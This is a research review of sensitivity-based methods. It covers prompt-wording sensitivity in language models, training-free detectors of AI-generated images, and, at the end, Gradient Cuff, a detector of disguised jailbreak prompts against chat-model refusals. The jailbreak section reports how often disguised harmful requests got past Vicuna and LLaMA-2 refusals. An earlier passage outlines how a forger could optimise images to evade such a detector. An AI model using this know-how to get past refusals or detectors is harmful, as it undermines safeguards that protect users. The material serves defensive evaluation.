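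The outcome measure also has a weakness, because several of the 12 templates end after the last answer option, without "Answer:" or any request for a letter. A letter is a less natural continuation of these prompts, which may lower its log probability. This could partly explain why, in all but the two smaller GPT-2 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the model's raw scores than the question did.

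Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring by log probability can greatly exaggerate a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. Human annotators also checked answers from two models on six test sets, and for 73% of questions the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates.

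### Forcing the displacement to zero

Liu and Chu tested the role of the displacement directly. They ran the model on one prompt, overwrote the hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a reworded prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the log probability with that of the reworded prompt. The results for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge were:

| Layer of the replacement | Mean difference in log probability |
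|---|---|
| None | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 |

The difference shrank in all eleven models on all four test sets, and shrank more when the replacement came later. Liu and Chu take this as proof that the displacement causes prompt sensitivity.

The experiment shows that the last token's hidden state transmits much of the effect of the wording. Some effect of this kind was inevitable, because the prompt ultimately affects the prediction only through that state, and replacing it at the top layer would reduce the difference to exactly zero. According to the inequality, zero displacement at any layer should mean zero difference. The 0.73 that remained must therefore come from something the bound leaves out, most likely the hidden states of the other tokens, which the later layers still use.

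Replacing the whole vector changes its direction and length together, so the replacement also cannot show whether a displacement of 70 does more harm than one of 35. Testing this would require moving the hidden state by set distances in several directions and comparing the effects.

Training results also cast doubt on the idea that dispersed hidden states cause the problem. If they did, drawing them together should reduce it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several ways of training models on many phrasings of the same instruction, including CoIN, which adds a contrastive loss meant to align the hidden states of different phrasings. CoIN did not reliably reduce how much performance on a given example varied with the phrasing. Sadrieh attributes this to CoIN aligning prompts that shared an answer instead of prompts that shared a meaning, so the result shows a failure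 of one method more than it refutes the idea. Resolving conflicts between the weight updates from different phrasings nearly halved the variance in fully fine-tuned models, without a loss term for hidden states.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Liu and Chu justify the first-order expansion on the grounds that the two prompts are close in meaning. But the expansion requires the prompts to be close in the hidden space, where Liu and Chu measured large distances. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

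Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state in 50 small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and recorded how far the model's final hidden state moved. Between dissimilar prompts, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The slope at the starting point does not predict such a jump, so the gradient norm times the distance could be smaller than the real change, and would then not be a bound. CLEVER gave misleading results on Goodfellow's staircase for the same reason.

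Between similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the distance, which fits the expansion better. This finding comes mainly from three pairs of prompts in a small model. Each pair differed only in its last word, so the finding may not hold for the 12 templates, which differ by whole sentences.

To find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers often use the same first-order formula to predict the effect of replacing one part's activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these predictions with the measured effects of real replacements. For the five most influential parts, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. Most of the error came from nonlinearity in the layers above the replaced part.

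Their correction adds the second-order term, ½ΔhᵀHΔh, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, in one case from 7.4% to 0.6%. For factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell only from 53% to 51%. In a small Pythia model, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47% because the displacement was too large for a single step. Splitting the path into five steps reduced that error to 18%. A second-order version of Liu and Chu's bound might therefore still be unreliable for large rewordings.

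### Hidden states that grow with depth

A displacement of 70 means little without the length of the vectors involved. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that if the outputs were independent vectors of length 1, the total after L layers would have a length of about √L. A later layer would then need an output of about that length to have much influence. Real growth is often faster. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or about eightfold over its 48 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports growth of several orders of magnitude in many models.

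The distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. At an angle of 30 degrees, two vectors of length 10 are 5.2 apart, and two of length 100 are 52 apart. A transformer normalises the last hidden state before computing its predictions, as the equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) show, so length alone does not affect the predictions. For example, final hidden states with lengths of 100 and 170 that point the same way are 70 apart but give the same prediction.

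Liu and Chu's comparison with image classifiers does not account for a difference in how they measured distances. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, and found that images of the same class drew closer together through most of the network. For the language models, they used raw distances. This difference could partly explain why representations clustered in the image classifier but dispersed in the language models. They do not report the language models' distances after scaling.

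This objection applies less to the bound than to the displacement. If longer vectors leave the output of the later layers unchanged, the gradient shrinks in proportion, so the product of displacement and gradient stays the same. There are signs of this in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, where the displacement drops suddenly at certain layers and the gradient norm jumps at the same layers. Growing vectors alone therefore cannot explain the bound's rise, although they may explain much of the rise to 70.

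Other evidence on dispersal is mixed. Sadrieh cites work by Aissi and colleagues in which the hidden states for prompts clustered more by shared words than by shared meaning. But *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images and text, the effects of three rewordings of a question about artistic style on the hidden states were more similar to the original question's effect in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

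### Comparing sentence encoders

Cosine similarity removes the problem of length, but text encoders, like image encoders, can still score well just by placing all their inputs close together. In many transformers, even the hidden states of random tokens point in similar directions, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls anisotropy.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, therefore reported a second measure when they compared encoders that turn sentences into embeddings. They altered 3,000 sentences by replacing, deleting or masking a set share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, then used each altered sentence as a search query. The encoder succeeded if the nearest of the 3,000 original embeddings was that of the sentence before it was altered. A random guess would succeed 1 time in 3,000. Matching tissue slides across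 scanners was the same kind of test.

With 90% of these words replaced by synonyms, BERT, a general-purpose language encoder, found the right sentence 46% of the time. SimCSE, which contrastive training had adapted to whole sentences, found it 84% of the time. Average cosine similarity alone would not have shown this difference in robustness, because it was 0.79 for BERT and 0.81 for SimCSE.

The study's method, CDAE, leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. One term in the training loss pulls each sentence's embedding towards that of its altered version and away from those of other sentences, and a second trains the network to reconstruct BERT's original embedding. On the same test, CDAE had a similarity of 0.85 and found 91% of the sentences. With 90% of the words masked, it found 66%, while SimCSE, the next best, found 16%. CDAE was trained on the same three kinds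 of edit used in the test, so its lead may be smaller on other kinds.

Retrieval is the fairer measure, but at these strengths it no longer tests robustness to rewording. The sentences average about nine words, and the synonyms came at random from a dictionary database, so many of the altered sentences probably differ in meaning from the originals. An encoder that tracks meaning closely should therefore give them different embeddings. For this reason, Heydari and colleagues describe the results as a measure of stability. They did not test whether the more stable embeddings work better in any application.

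## Detecting AI-generated images by perturbing them

When testers compare encoders, they treat a large movement of the embedding as a weakness in the encoder. A detector of AI-generated images can use the same measurement to compare images with a single encoder. It assumes that slight noise moves the embedding of a generated picture more than that of a photograph, so a large movement is evidence that the image was generated and not necessarily a fault in the encoder.

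### RIGID and its main rival

He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, turned this assumption into a detector. It adds Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation λ, to an image x and runs both versions through an encoder f, for which they chose DINOv2. It labels the image as generated if

cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ ε.

The threshold ε depends only on real images. If 95% of a sample of photographs have a similarity above 0.93, a threshold of 0.93 will wrongly flag about 5% of photographs like them. Researchers call such methods training-free because nobody has to collect generated images or train a classifier on them.

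He and colleagues tested RIGID on nine generators that imitate ImageNet photographs and seven that imitate bedroom pictures from the LSUN collection. The average AUROC was 0.867 on ImageNet and 0.877 on LSUN-Bedroom, so a random generated image scored lower than a random real one about 87% of the time. On ImageNet, AUROC ranged across generators from 0.721 for DiT, a diffusion model with high image quality, to 0.939 for the older BigGAN.

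RIGID's main rival was AEROBLADE, another training-free detector, which Jonas Ricker and two colleagues published in 2024. Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture and use an autoencoder to convert it to pixels. AEROBLADE compresses and rebuilds an image with such an autoencoder. A generated image tends to change less than a photograph because it came out of a similar autoencoder. This is also a sensitivity test in Chen's framework, but AEROBLADE treats low sensitivity as a sign of a generated image, while RIGID treats it as a sign of a photograph. Chen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.593 for AEROBLADE on ImageNet and 0.595 on LSUN-Bedroom, more than 0.25 below RIGID.

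### What the similarity score measures

He and colleagues argue that RIGID compares the gradient norms of a smoothed similarity. They define

G(x) = E[cos(f(x + δ), f(x))],

the average similarity over draws of noise. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages, then gives the gradient (with the reference embedding f(x) held fixed) as

∇G(x) = E[δ cos(f(x + δ), f(x))] / λ².

In this formula, δ multiplies the similarity inside the average. RIGID uses the similarity without multiplying it by δ, so it estimates G rather than the gradient of G.

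The gradient and the average similarity can behave differently because similarity reaches its maximum at zero noise. Suppose similarity falls off equally in all directions, as 1 − a‖δ‖². For every noise vector δ, the opposite vector −δ is equally likely and gives the same similarity, so the products in the formula cancel and the gradient is zero for any a. The average similarity is 1 − anλ², where n is the number of pixel values, so doubling a doubles the average drop in similarity.

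The second-order formula for the similarity drop implies that, for small noise, the score depends on the encoder's Jacobian at that image and measures average-case sensitivity. He and colleagues are therefore right that the score reflects a derivative, but that derivative is the embedding's. The score measures the curvature of the similarity rather than its slope.

### When photographs are the less steady images

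RIGID's usual noise is too strong for the second-order formula, and that affects which images look more sensitive. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* rebuilt the detector and ran it on 800 ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators. The table gives the average similarity for some of these image sets at three noise levels, measured on a scale where white is 1.

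| Source of images | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.9952 | 0.9465 | 0.3889 |
| BigGAN | 0.9623 | 0.8109 | 0.4184 |
| GLIDE | 0.9615 | 0.8747 | 0.4623 |
| Wukong | 0.9934 | 0.9531 | 0.6371 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9948 | 0.9568 | 0.6500 |

Under that formula, five times as much noise should produce 25 times the similarity drop. When the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the drop for photographs grew only about 11-fold, from 0.0048 to 0.0535. For the seven generators, it grew between 3-fold and 8-fold. The embeddings of photographs are therefore steadier at first but lose that advantage as the noise increases. At 0.05, they moved further than those of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, a related model.

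The AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.53 at the lowest noise level to 0.41 and then 0.15 as the noise increased. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate photographs as more likely to be generated than the generated images themselves. At a noise level of 0.3, this happened with six of the seven generators. Setting a threshold using only photographs would not reveal the reversal, because photographs provide no information about how generated images will score.

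He et al. had found that RIGID detected generated images well at noise levels up to 0.17, and concluded that it does not depend much on the noise level. The audit used a smaller version of DINOv2, which probably lowered its scores. The reversal is still hard to dismiss, because a second run with fresh noise gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.989) and a sign error would have affected every generator. The audit's proposed explanation, which it did not test, is that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder produces locally smooth images, whose embeddings stay steady once the noise exceeds that of a normal camera sensor.

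### Faces, and what blur adds

*Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (Tsai, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports a different weakness of RIGID, found by testing it on DF40, a collection of AI-generated and manipulated faces. RIGID's AUROC averaged 0.735 over 16 subsets, but was below 0.5 on faces from HeyGen, CollabDiff and Midjourney 6.

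They used Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image influence a network's output, to see which parts made the embedding move. Noise covers the whole picture evenly, and the background contributed more to the movement than the face did, so any flaws in the face had little effect on the score. A slight Gaussian blur mainly affected the face, or the eyes in the case of CollabDiff. Using blur instead of noise raised the average AUROC to 0.867.

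Noise of a given strength changes every image by about the same amount, but blur removes fine detail, so it changes a finely detailed image more than a smooth one. An image can therefore score as sensitive just because blur changed it more. Tsai and colleagues checked this by dropping the encoder and using the total change in pixel values as the score.

| Generator | Pixel change alone | DINOv2 similarity |
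|---|---|---|
| CollabDiff (faces) | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces) | 0.477 | 0.933 |
| ADM (general) | 0.221 | 0.640 |
| VQDM (general) | 0.221 | 0.812 |

For CollabDiff, the encoder added nothing to the pixel measure, because the generated faces contained more fine detail than real ones. For StyleGAN2, the amount of detail did not help distinguish generated images from real ones, so detection depended entirely on the encoder. On general pictures from ADM and VQDM, the real photographs had more detail to lose than the generated images, so the pixel measure ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing that ranking for ADM would give 0.779, better than the encoder's 0.640, but a tester would need to know in advance to reverse it.

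A variant called Contrastive Blur compares a blurred copy of an image with a sharpened one, made by adding to the original the detail that blurring removes. It raised the average on faces from 0.867 to 0.888. If embeddings moved in proportion to the perturbation, Contrastive Blur would double every displacement and leave the ranking of images unchanged, so the improvement must come from the encoder's nonlinearity.

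Blur works poorly on general pictures, so Tsai and colleagues combined it with noise in a detector called MINDER. It measures the similarity drop under each perturbation and keeps the smaller one, so an image counts as generated only if both drops exceed the threshold. The paper writes this rule as the union of the two conditions, but it is their intersection. GenImage, the set of general pictures in the table, contains ImageNet photographs and images from eight generators.

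| Score | DF40 faces | GenImage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.771 |
| Blur | 0.867 | 0.539 | 0.703 |
| Larger drop | 0.787 | 0.666 | 0.727 |
| Smaller drop (MINDER) | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.820 |

MINDER does slightly worse than the better single perturbation on each set, but the user does not need to know whether a picture shows a face. MINDER hardly detects edits to part of a real picture, with an average AUROC of 0.53 for face swaps and 0.55 for face reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another's face. An embedding summarises the whole image, and in these cases most of the image is a genuine photograph.

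### Fine detail and patches

DINOv2 learned partly by matching embeddings of different crops of the same photograph, each resized to a standard size. Choi, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, noticed that resizing strongly changes the differences between neighbouring pixels. They reasoned that an encoder trained this way should tolerate changes to fine detail in photographs, but less well in generated images.

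Their detector, WaRPAD, therefore perturbs only the fine detail. It first resizes the image to 896 or 1,344 pixels a side and cuts it into 16 or 36 patches of 224 by 224 pixels. It then splits each patch with a Haar wavelet, which at the chosen setting separates the average of each 4 by 4 block of pixels from the variation within the block, and removes a tenth of that variation. For example, a pixel value of 140 in a block that averages 100 becomes 136. The final score is the average similarity over the patches.

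Synthbuster, one of the test sets, contains unprocessed camera photographs and images from nine generators. WaRPAD achieved an AUROC of 0.834 on it, compared with 0.587 for RIGID. Versions with only some of WaRPAD's components scored at most 0.656, so the improvement depends on combining the perturbation with the patches.

The method is sensitive to its settings. With wavelets that follow smooth gradients more closely than Haar does, the AUROC on Synthbuster was between 0.45 and 0.54, near chance, because photographs were no longer stable under the perturbation. Choi and colleagues also used the larger image size for Synthbuster and the smaller one for the other test sets, so someone checking a single image of unknown origin would not know which size to use.

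WaRPAD perturbs an image by smoothing it mildly, which, like blur, changes a detailed image more than a plain one. The score therefore depends on both the encoder's sensitivity and the amount of detail in the image. Dividing each similarity drop by the squared size of the pixel change would help separate the two.

### Looking inside the encoder

RIGID, MINDER and WaRPAD all read the embedding from the encoder's last layer. In *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity at every layer. They used CLIP instead of DINOv2, and defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, instead of noise. They chose layer 13 of 24 for all later tests because it had the highest AUROC on a sample of labelled real and generated images.

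On GenImage, the average AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.813 for RIGID. On Forensics Small, which has images from 4,803 generators, it was 0.891, compared with 0.638. The best detector trained on generated images reached 0.847 on Forensics Small.

Although CLIP's weights stay fixed, this method is not training-free in the same sense as RIGID, because the search for a layer requires labelled examples of generated images. Huang and colleagues used a sample 30% as large as the test set, and smaller samples sometimes led to a worse layer. They also chose the type and strength of blur based on detection performance. The result on Forensics Small is more convincing because the layer chosen on GenImage worked there without a new search.

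The comparison with RIGID changes the encoder, the perturbation and the layer at once. When Huang and colleagues kept their method but replaced CLIP with DINOv2, the AUROC fell to 0.820 on GenImage, almost the same as RIGID's, and to 0.732 on Forensics Small. They also tried other perturbations with CLIP, searching for the best layer for each one.

| Perturbation | Best layer | GenImage | Forensics Small |
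|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 13 | 0.930 | 0.891 |
| Zoom blur | 13 | 0.909 | 0.863 |
| Elastic distortion | 13 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Contrast | 13 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| JPEG compression | 24 | 0.820 | 0.779 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Shot noise | 24 | 0.732 | 0.708 |
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

The last layer worked best for all three kinds of noise and for compression, so intermediate layers are better only for certain perturbations. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* reports consistent results. With DINOv2 and noise of 0.05, moving to a middle layer raised the AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.41 to 0.52, but lowered it for VQDM from 0.83 to 0.48 and barely changed the overall AUROC.

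Huang and colleagues explain the advantage by intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing much information. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if each point has a thousand coordinates. One can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is m⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for half of the points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions.

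In both CLIP and DINOv2, the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings rose through the early layers and fell towards the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that the early layers build up many features and the later ones discard whatever is irrelevant to recognising objects, including subtle traces left by an image generator. CLIP's dimension was higher than DINOv2's, and they attribute its better results to this difference.

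The problem with this explanation is that the calculation doesn't involve a perturbation or distinguish real images from generated ones. Each layer's intrinsic dimension stays the same however the tester later perturbs the images. If a high dimension were enough to make a layer the best detector, the middle layers should also have been the best detectors when the perturbation was noise.

### The retests beside the first claims

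Pin-Yu Chen, who wrote the overview that describes these methods as sensitivity analysis, also co-authored RIGID, MINDER and the intermediate-layer detector, so results from other teams are valuable. The table gives average AUROC from two groups of retests. The first two rows come from Huang and colleagues, and the other three come from Choi and colleagues, who had no part in RIGID or MINDER.

| Test set | RIGID | MINDER | AEROBLADE | New method |
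|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 0.813 | 0.787 | 0.747 | 0.930 (layer 13) |
| Forensics Small | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.891 (layer 13) |
| GenImage | 0.820 | 0.655 | 0.928 | 0.946 (WaRPAD) |
| Synthbuster | 0.587 | 0.518 | 0.703 | 0.834 (WaRPAD) |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.522 | 0.934 (WaRPAD) |

RIGID's results are consistent across tests on the kind of images used in the original study. Three teams measured scores between 0.812 and 0.820 on GenImage, and the retest on LSUN-Bedroom came within two points of the original 0.877. But on Forensics Small and Synthbuster, the detector was only moderately better than chance. Choi and colleagues found no official code for RIGID or MINDER and wrote their own, which may explain why their figure for MINDER on GenImage is so much lower than the other team's.

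AEROBLADE's results depend on how the tester prepares the images. Its AUROC on GenImage was 0.747 in one retest and 0.928 in the other. Choi and colleagues found that preserving an image's original dimensions was crucial. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, changing the cropping and resizing procedure lowered the AUROC of an AEROBLADE-style score on BigGAN images from 0.911 to 0.528.

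Results from Choi and colleagues cast doubt on part of RIGID's reported lead over AEROBLADE. In tests by He and colleagues, RIGID also beat AEROBLADE on Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Wukong images, but Choi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for AEROBLADE and 0.68 to 0.78 for RIGID. RIGID's lead on LSUN-Bedroom is more secure, since AEROBLADE was near chance there in both studies. Many generators in that test do not use an autoencoder like the one AEROBLADE relies on.

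Resizing may also have contributed to RIGID's poor result on Synthbuster. Some images in that dataset measure 4,928 by 3,264 pixels, and RIGID shrinks every image to 224 by 224 before adding noise, which removes most of the fine detail that a generator might have got wrong.

### Why photographs might be steadier

Chen attributes RIGID's success to DINOv2's training on only real images and altered copies of them, which makes its embeddings of real images less sensitive to noise. This is plausible because DINOv2 was trained to produce similar embeddings for a photograph and its altered copies, but never trained to do so for generated images.

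Tsai and colleagues' comparison of encoders supports part of it. On general pictures with noise, the AUROC was between 0.786 and 0.926 for DINOv2 and the related encoders iBOT and DINO, which all learned without labels to match altered versions of the same image. It was 0.590 for CLIP and 0.723 for another encoder trained on images with text, and 0.680 for a transformer trained on class labels. Larger versions of DINOv2 also did better than the smallest one tested.

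But the weaker encoders also learned from large collections of photographs, so familiarity with photographs does not seem to be enough for noise to work. The training objective seems to matter more than whether the training data included real images. Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with WaRPAD, which scored between 0.707 and 0.834 on Synthbuster with four encoders trained to ignore cropping, and 0.486 and 0.620 with two trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. With RIGID, however, the best of the six encoders was BEiT, one of the two trained to fill in hidden parts, which scored 0.619. The encoders also differed in size and training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the objective.

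The results for blur are harder to reconcile with Chen's explanation. Under slight blur, the AUROC on general pictures was 0.437 for the smallest DINOv2, 0.328 for DINO and 0.301 for CLIP. These values are all below 0.5, so photographs were less stable than generated images, whereas noise had given the opposite result with the same encoders and pictures. An encoder that was simply more stable on familiar images should have been more stable on them under both noise and blur. A better explanation is that blur removes more detail from a detailed photograph than from a smooth generated image.

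The photographs also do not need to come from a dataset that DINOv2 was trained on. RIGID did slightly better on LSUN-Bedroom, which Choi and colleagues describe as absent from DINOv2's training data, than on GenImage, whose photographs come from ImageNet.

A direct test would train the same encoder twice, once on photographs alone and once on a mix of photographs and generated images, and compare the similarity drops. None of these studies did this. The question matters more as generated images spread across the web, where developers collect training data. If Chen's explanation is right, training on generated images as well should make an encoder less sensitive to perturbations of them, and RIGID would lose the difference it uses to detect them.

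Such an encoder could still be useful for detection, because the position of an image's embedding can reveal its origin without any measurement of how far it moves. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a single linear layer on the unperturbed embeddings of several encoders, using 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and an equal number of photographs. The classifier transferred well to other diffusion models with the larger encoders, but did poorly on newer generators such as Flux and Firefly with the smaller ones. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) attributes a similar result to a broad, low-frequency signal in the embeddings of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. However, the classifier needs generated images for training. In the fragility audit, a simple distance to known photographs reached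 an AUROC of only 0.57.

### Newer generators

Most of the generators in the original RIGID tests date from 2022 or earlier. On Synthbuster, Choi and colleagues found that RIGID scored close to chance on Adobe's Firefly (0.519) and below chance on DALL-E 3 (0.442). WaRPAD scored 0.927 on Firefly but only 0.422 on DALL-E 3.

Measurements with much weaker noise give more favourable results. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Mu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which uses a perturbation score as one of three signals. To compute the score, RACE applies three kinds of noise with a standard deviation of one gray level and measures the drop in similarity at layer 12 of DINOv2. It then subtracts the median drop for photographs and divides by the spread of those drops. The other two signals are the distance from an image's embedding to those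 of known photographs and an analysis of fine pixel traces. None of the three needs generated images for training.

The tests included images from recent systems such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. On QwenImageBench, a set of images from newer generators, adding the perturbation score raised the average precision (another summary of detection accuracy, with a maximum of 1) from 0.808 to 0.935. It rose from 0.864 to 0.988 on another set, EvalGEN, but fell slightly on GenImage, from 0.931 to 0.918. Sensitivity to noise therefore still helps detect images from the newest generators, at least when combined with other evidence. Mu and colleagues did not report how well the perturbation score works alone, and they did not include RIGID among the detectors they compared.

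They also tested how well a threshold set on some photographs works on photographs from other sources. They aimed for false alarms on 5% of real images, but the actual rate was 2.2% on LSUN, 7.9% on ImageNet and 9.1% on Open Images, which was not used to set the threshold. RIGID's threshold also depends on future photographs resembling the sample, and AUROC does not show when they don't.

### Compression and deliberate evasion

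Compression can affect both a detector and the test used to evaluate it. In GenImage, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files, so a detector could score well by recognising the file format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* saved every image as a high-quality JPEG to remove this difference. The AUROC of the RIGID-style score fell only slightly, from 0.692 to 0.682, and then to 0.675 with further compression to a quality setting of 50. These results are for noise of 0.05. The paper did not repeat the check at 0.01, where detection was best and faint traces of the file format might matter more.

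Blur tests are more vulnerable to JPEG compression, which discards the fine detail they rely on. Tsai and colleagues found that compression greatly weakened their blur score. MINDER held up better because it also uses noise. The intermediate-layer detector relies on blur too, so it may have the same weakness.

When Mu and colleagues compressed the images in the ARForensics test set to quality 50, RACE's average precision stayed at about 0.90, while a leading trained detector's fell from nearly 1 to about 0.67. Before compression, the perturbation score had added less than one point to RACE's precision on that set, so the test shows that the whole system tolerates compression but gives little evidence about whether the perturbation score does.

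The robustness tests of RIGID, MINDER and WaRPAD used ordinary corruptions, and the fragility audit explicitly left out changes made to defeat a detector. Such an attack looks feasible because DINOv2 is publicly available. A forger could compute how each pixel affects the average similarity over many draws of noise, then adjust the picture slightly to raise that average above the threshold. Keeping the detector's noise secret would offer little protection, because the forger would optimise the average rather than the result of any single draw. The same method could lower the similarity of a genuine photograph until the detector flagged it as generated.

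## Gradient norms as a warning of harmful prompts and confident errors

RIGID and its successors flag an image when a perturbation moves its embedding unusually far. Researchers have looked for a similar warning sign in language models, using the gradient of a loss instead of the movement of an embedding. Some want to catch prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and others false answers that the model gives confidently.

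### The refusal loss

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can disguise a request so that the model answers it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the fact that a chat model chooses its words partly at random. The same disguised request may therefore get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If p(x) is the probability that the model refuses prompt x, the refusal loss is

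φ(x) = 1 − p(x).

Since p(x) is unknown, the method samples N answers and uses the share that are not refusals:

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N.

An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". f is the share of answers that are not refusals, so 3 refusals in 10 answers give an f of 0.7. Hu and colleagues plotted f around harmful and benign prompts and found it lower and steeper around the harmful ones.

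### A gradient without derivatives

Backpropagation cannot compute the gradient of f, because choosing a word and searching for a phrase are both all-or-nothing steps. If the random choices are held fixed, f is flat except at its jumps, like the staircase that misled CLEVER. Gradient Cuff instead shifts the token embeddings and measures how much f changes. It draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P from a standard Gaussian distribution, adds μuᵢ to every token embedding in the prompt, and samples N answers to each shifted version. The estimate is

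g = (1/P) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ.

The fraction approximates the slope of f along uᵢ, which is uᵢ·∇f for a smooth function. Multiplying by uᵢ and averaging over many draws gives back ∇f, because the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix. (The published formula leaves out the division by P, but the norms in the paper fit the version that includes it.)

The test first rejects any prompt for which f is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more than half the time. It then rejects any remaining prompt for which ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold using only benign prompts, as RIGID's user does with photographs, to keep false alarms within a chosen limit, such as 5%.

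For example, take embeddings with two coordinates, N = 10, μ = 0.1 and the shift directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the model refuses a disguised request in 2 of 10 samples, so f is 0.8 and the prompt passes the first step. After the two shifts, f is 0.3 and 0.7. The slopes are −5 and −1, so g is (−2.5, −0.5), with a norm of about 2.5. For a benign prompt, f might start at 1 and be 1 and 0.9 after the two shifts. The slopes are then 0 and −1, and the norm is 0.5. A threshold of 1 would reject the first prompt and accept the second.

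Each prompt in the example needs 30 sampled answers, 10 for the original and 10 for each shifted version. The full test takes N(P + 1) queries, where N is the number of answers sampled per version and P is the number of shifted versions. Hu and colleagues set both N and P to 10, for a total of 110 queries, although a prompt that fails the first step needs only 10.

### Results on two models from 2023

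Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests in six ways and tried them on Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. When limited to rejecting 5% of benign requests, the test cut the average success rate of the disguised requests from 76.7% to 25.7%. The table compares the test with alternatives on the same model.

| Defence | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts refused (%) |
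|---|---|---|
| First step only | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient Cuff, 1% limit | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Gradient Cuff, 5% limit | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | 77.3 | 4.0 |

The perplexity filter rejects text to which the model assigns a low probability. SmoothLLM scrambles some characters in many copies of the prompt and combines the answers. Gradient Cuff did much better than both, and about as well as LLaMA Guard 2, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which is harder to mislead, Gradient Cuff refused 88.3% of the harmful prompts, compared with 76.0% for LLaMA Guard 2.

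Keyword matching inflates the success rates because it counts any answer without an apology as a success, even if the answer is useless or harmless. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the method reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 46.4% to 13.0%. This relative reduction was slightly larger than with keyword matching, so the choice of judge does not explain the benefit. Chen cautions that AI judges also have faults, such as biases from their training data.

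### What the norm responds to

The gradient step accounts for most of the improvement on Vicuna, but the norm does not measure a local slope. Token embeddings in these models have 4,096 coordinates. Random vectors in so many dimensions have a length of about 64 and are nearly at right angles to one another, so the formula reduces to

‖g‖ ≈ √(4096/P) / μ × r,

where r is the root mean square change in f over the P shifts. With P = 10 and μ = 0.02, the values in the experiments, this is about 1,012r. The norm is therefore a rescaled count of how often random noise turns answers into refusals, or the reverse. Its highest possible value is about 1,012, when all the answers switch. For one kind of harmful prompt on LLaMA-2, the median norm was 1,013. For at least half of these prompts, the model answered the original every time and refused all ten shifted versions every time.

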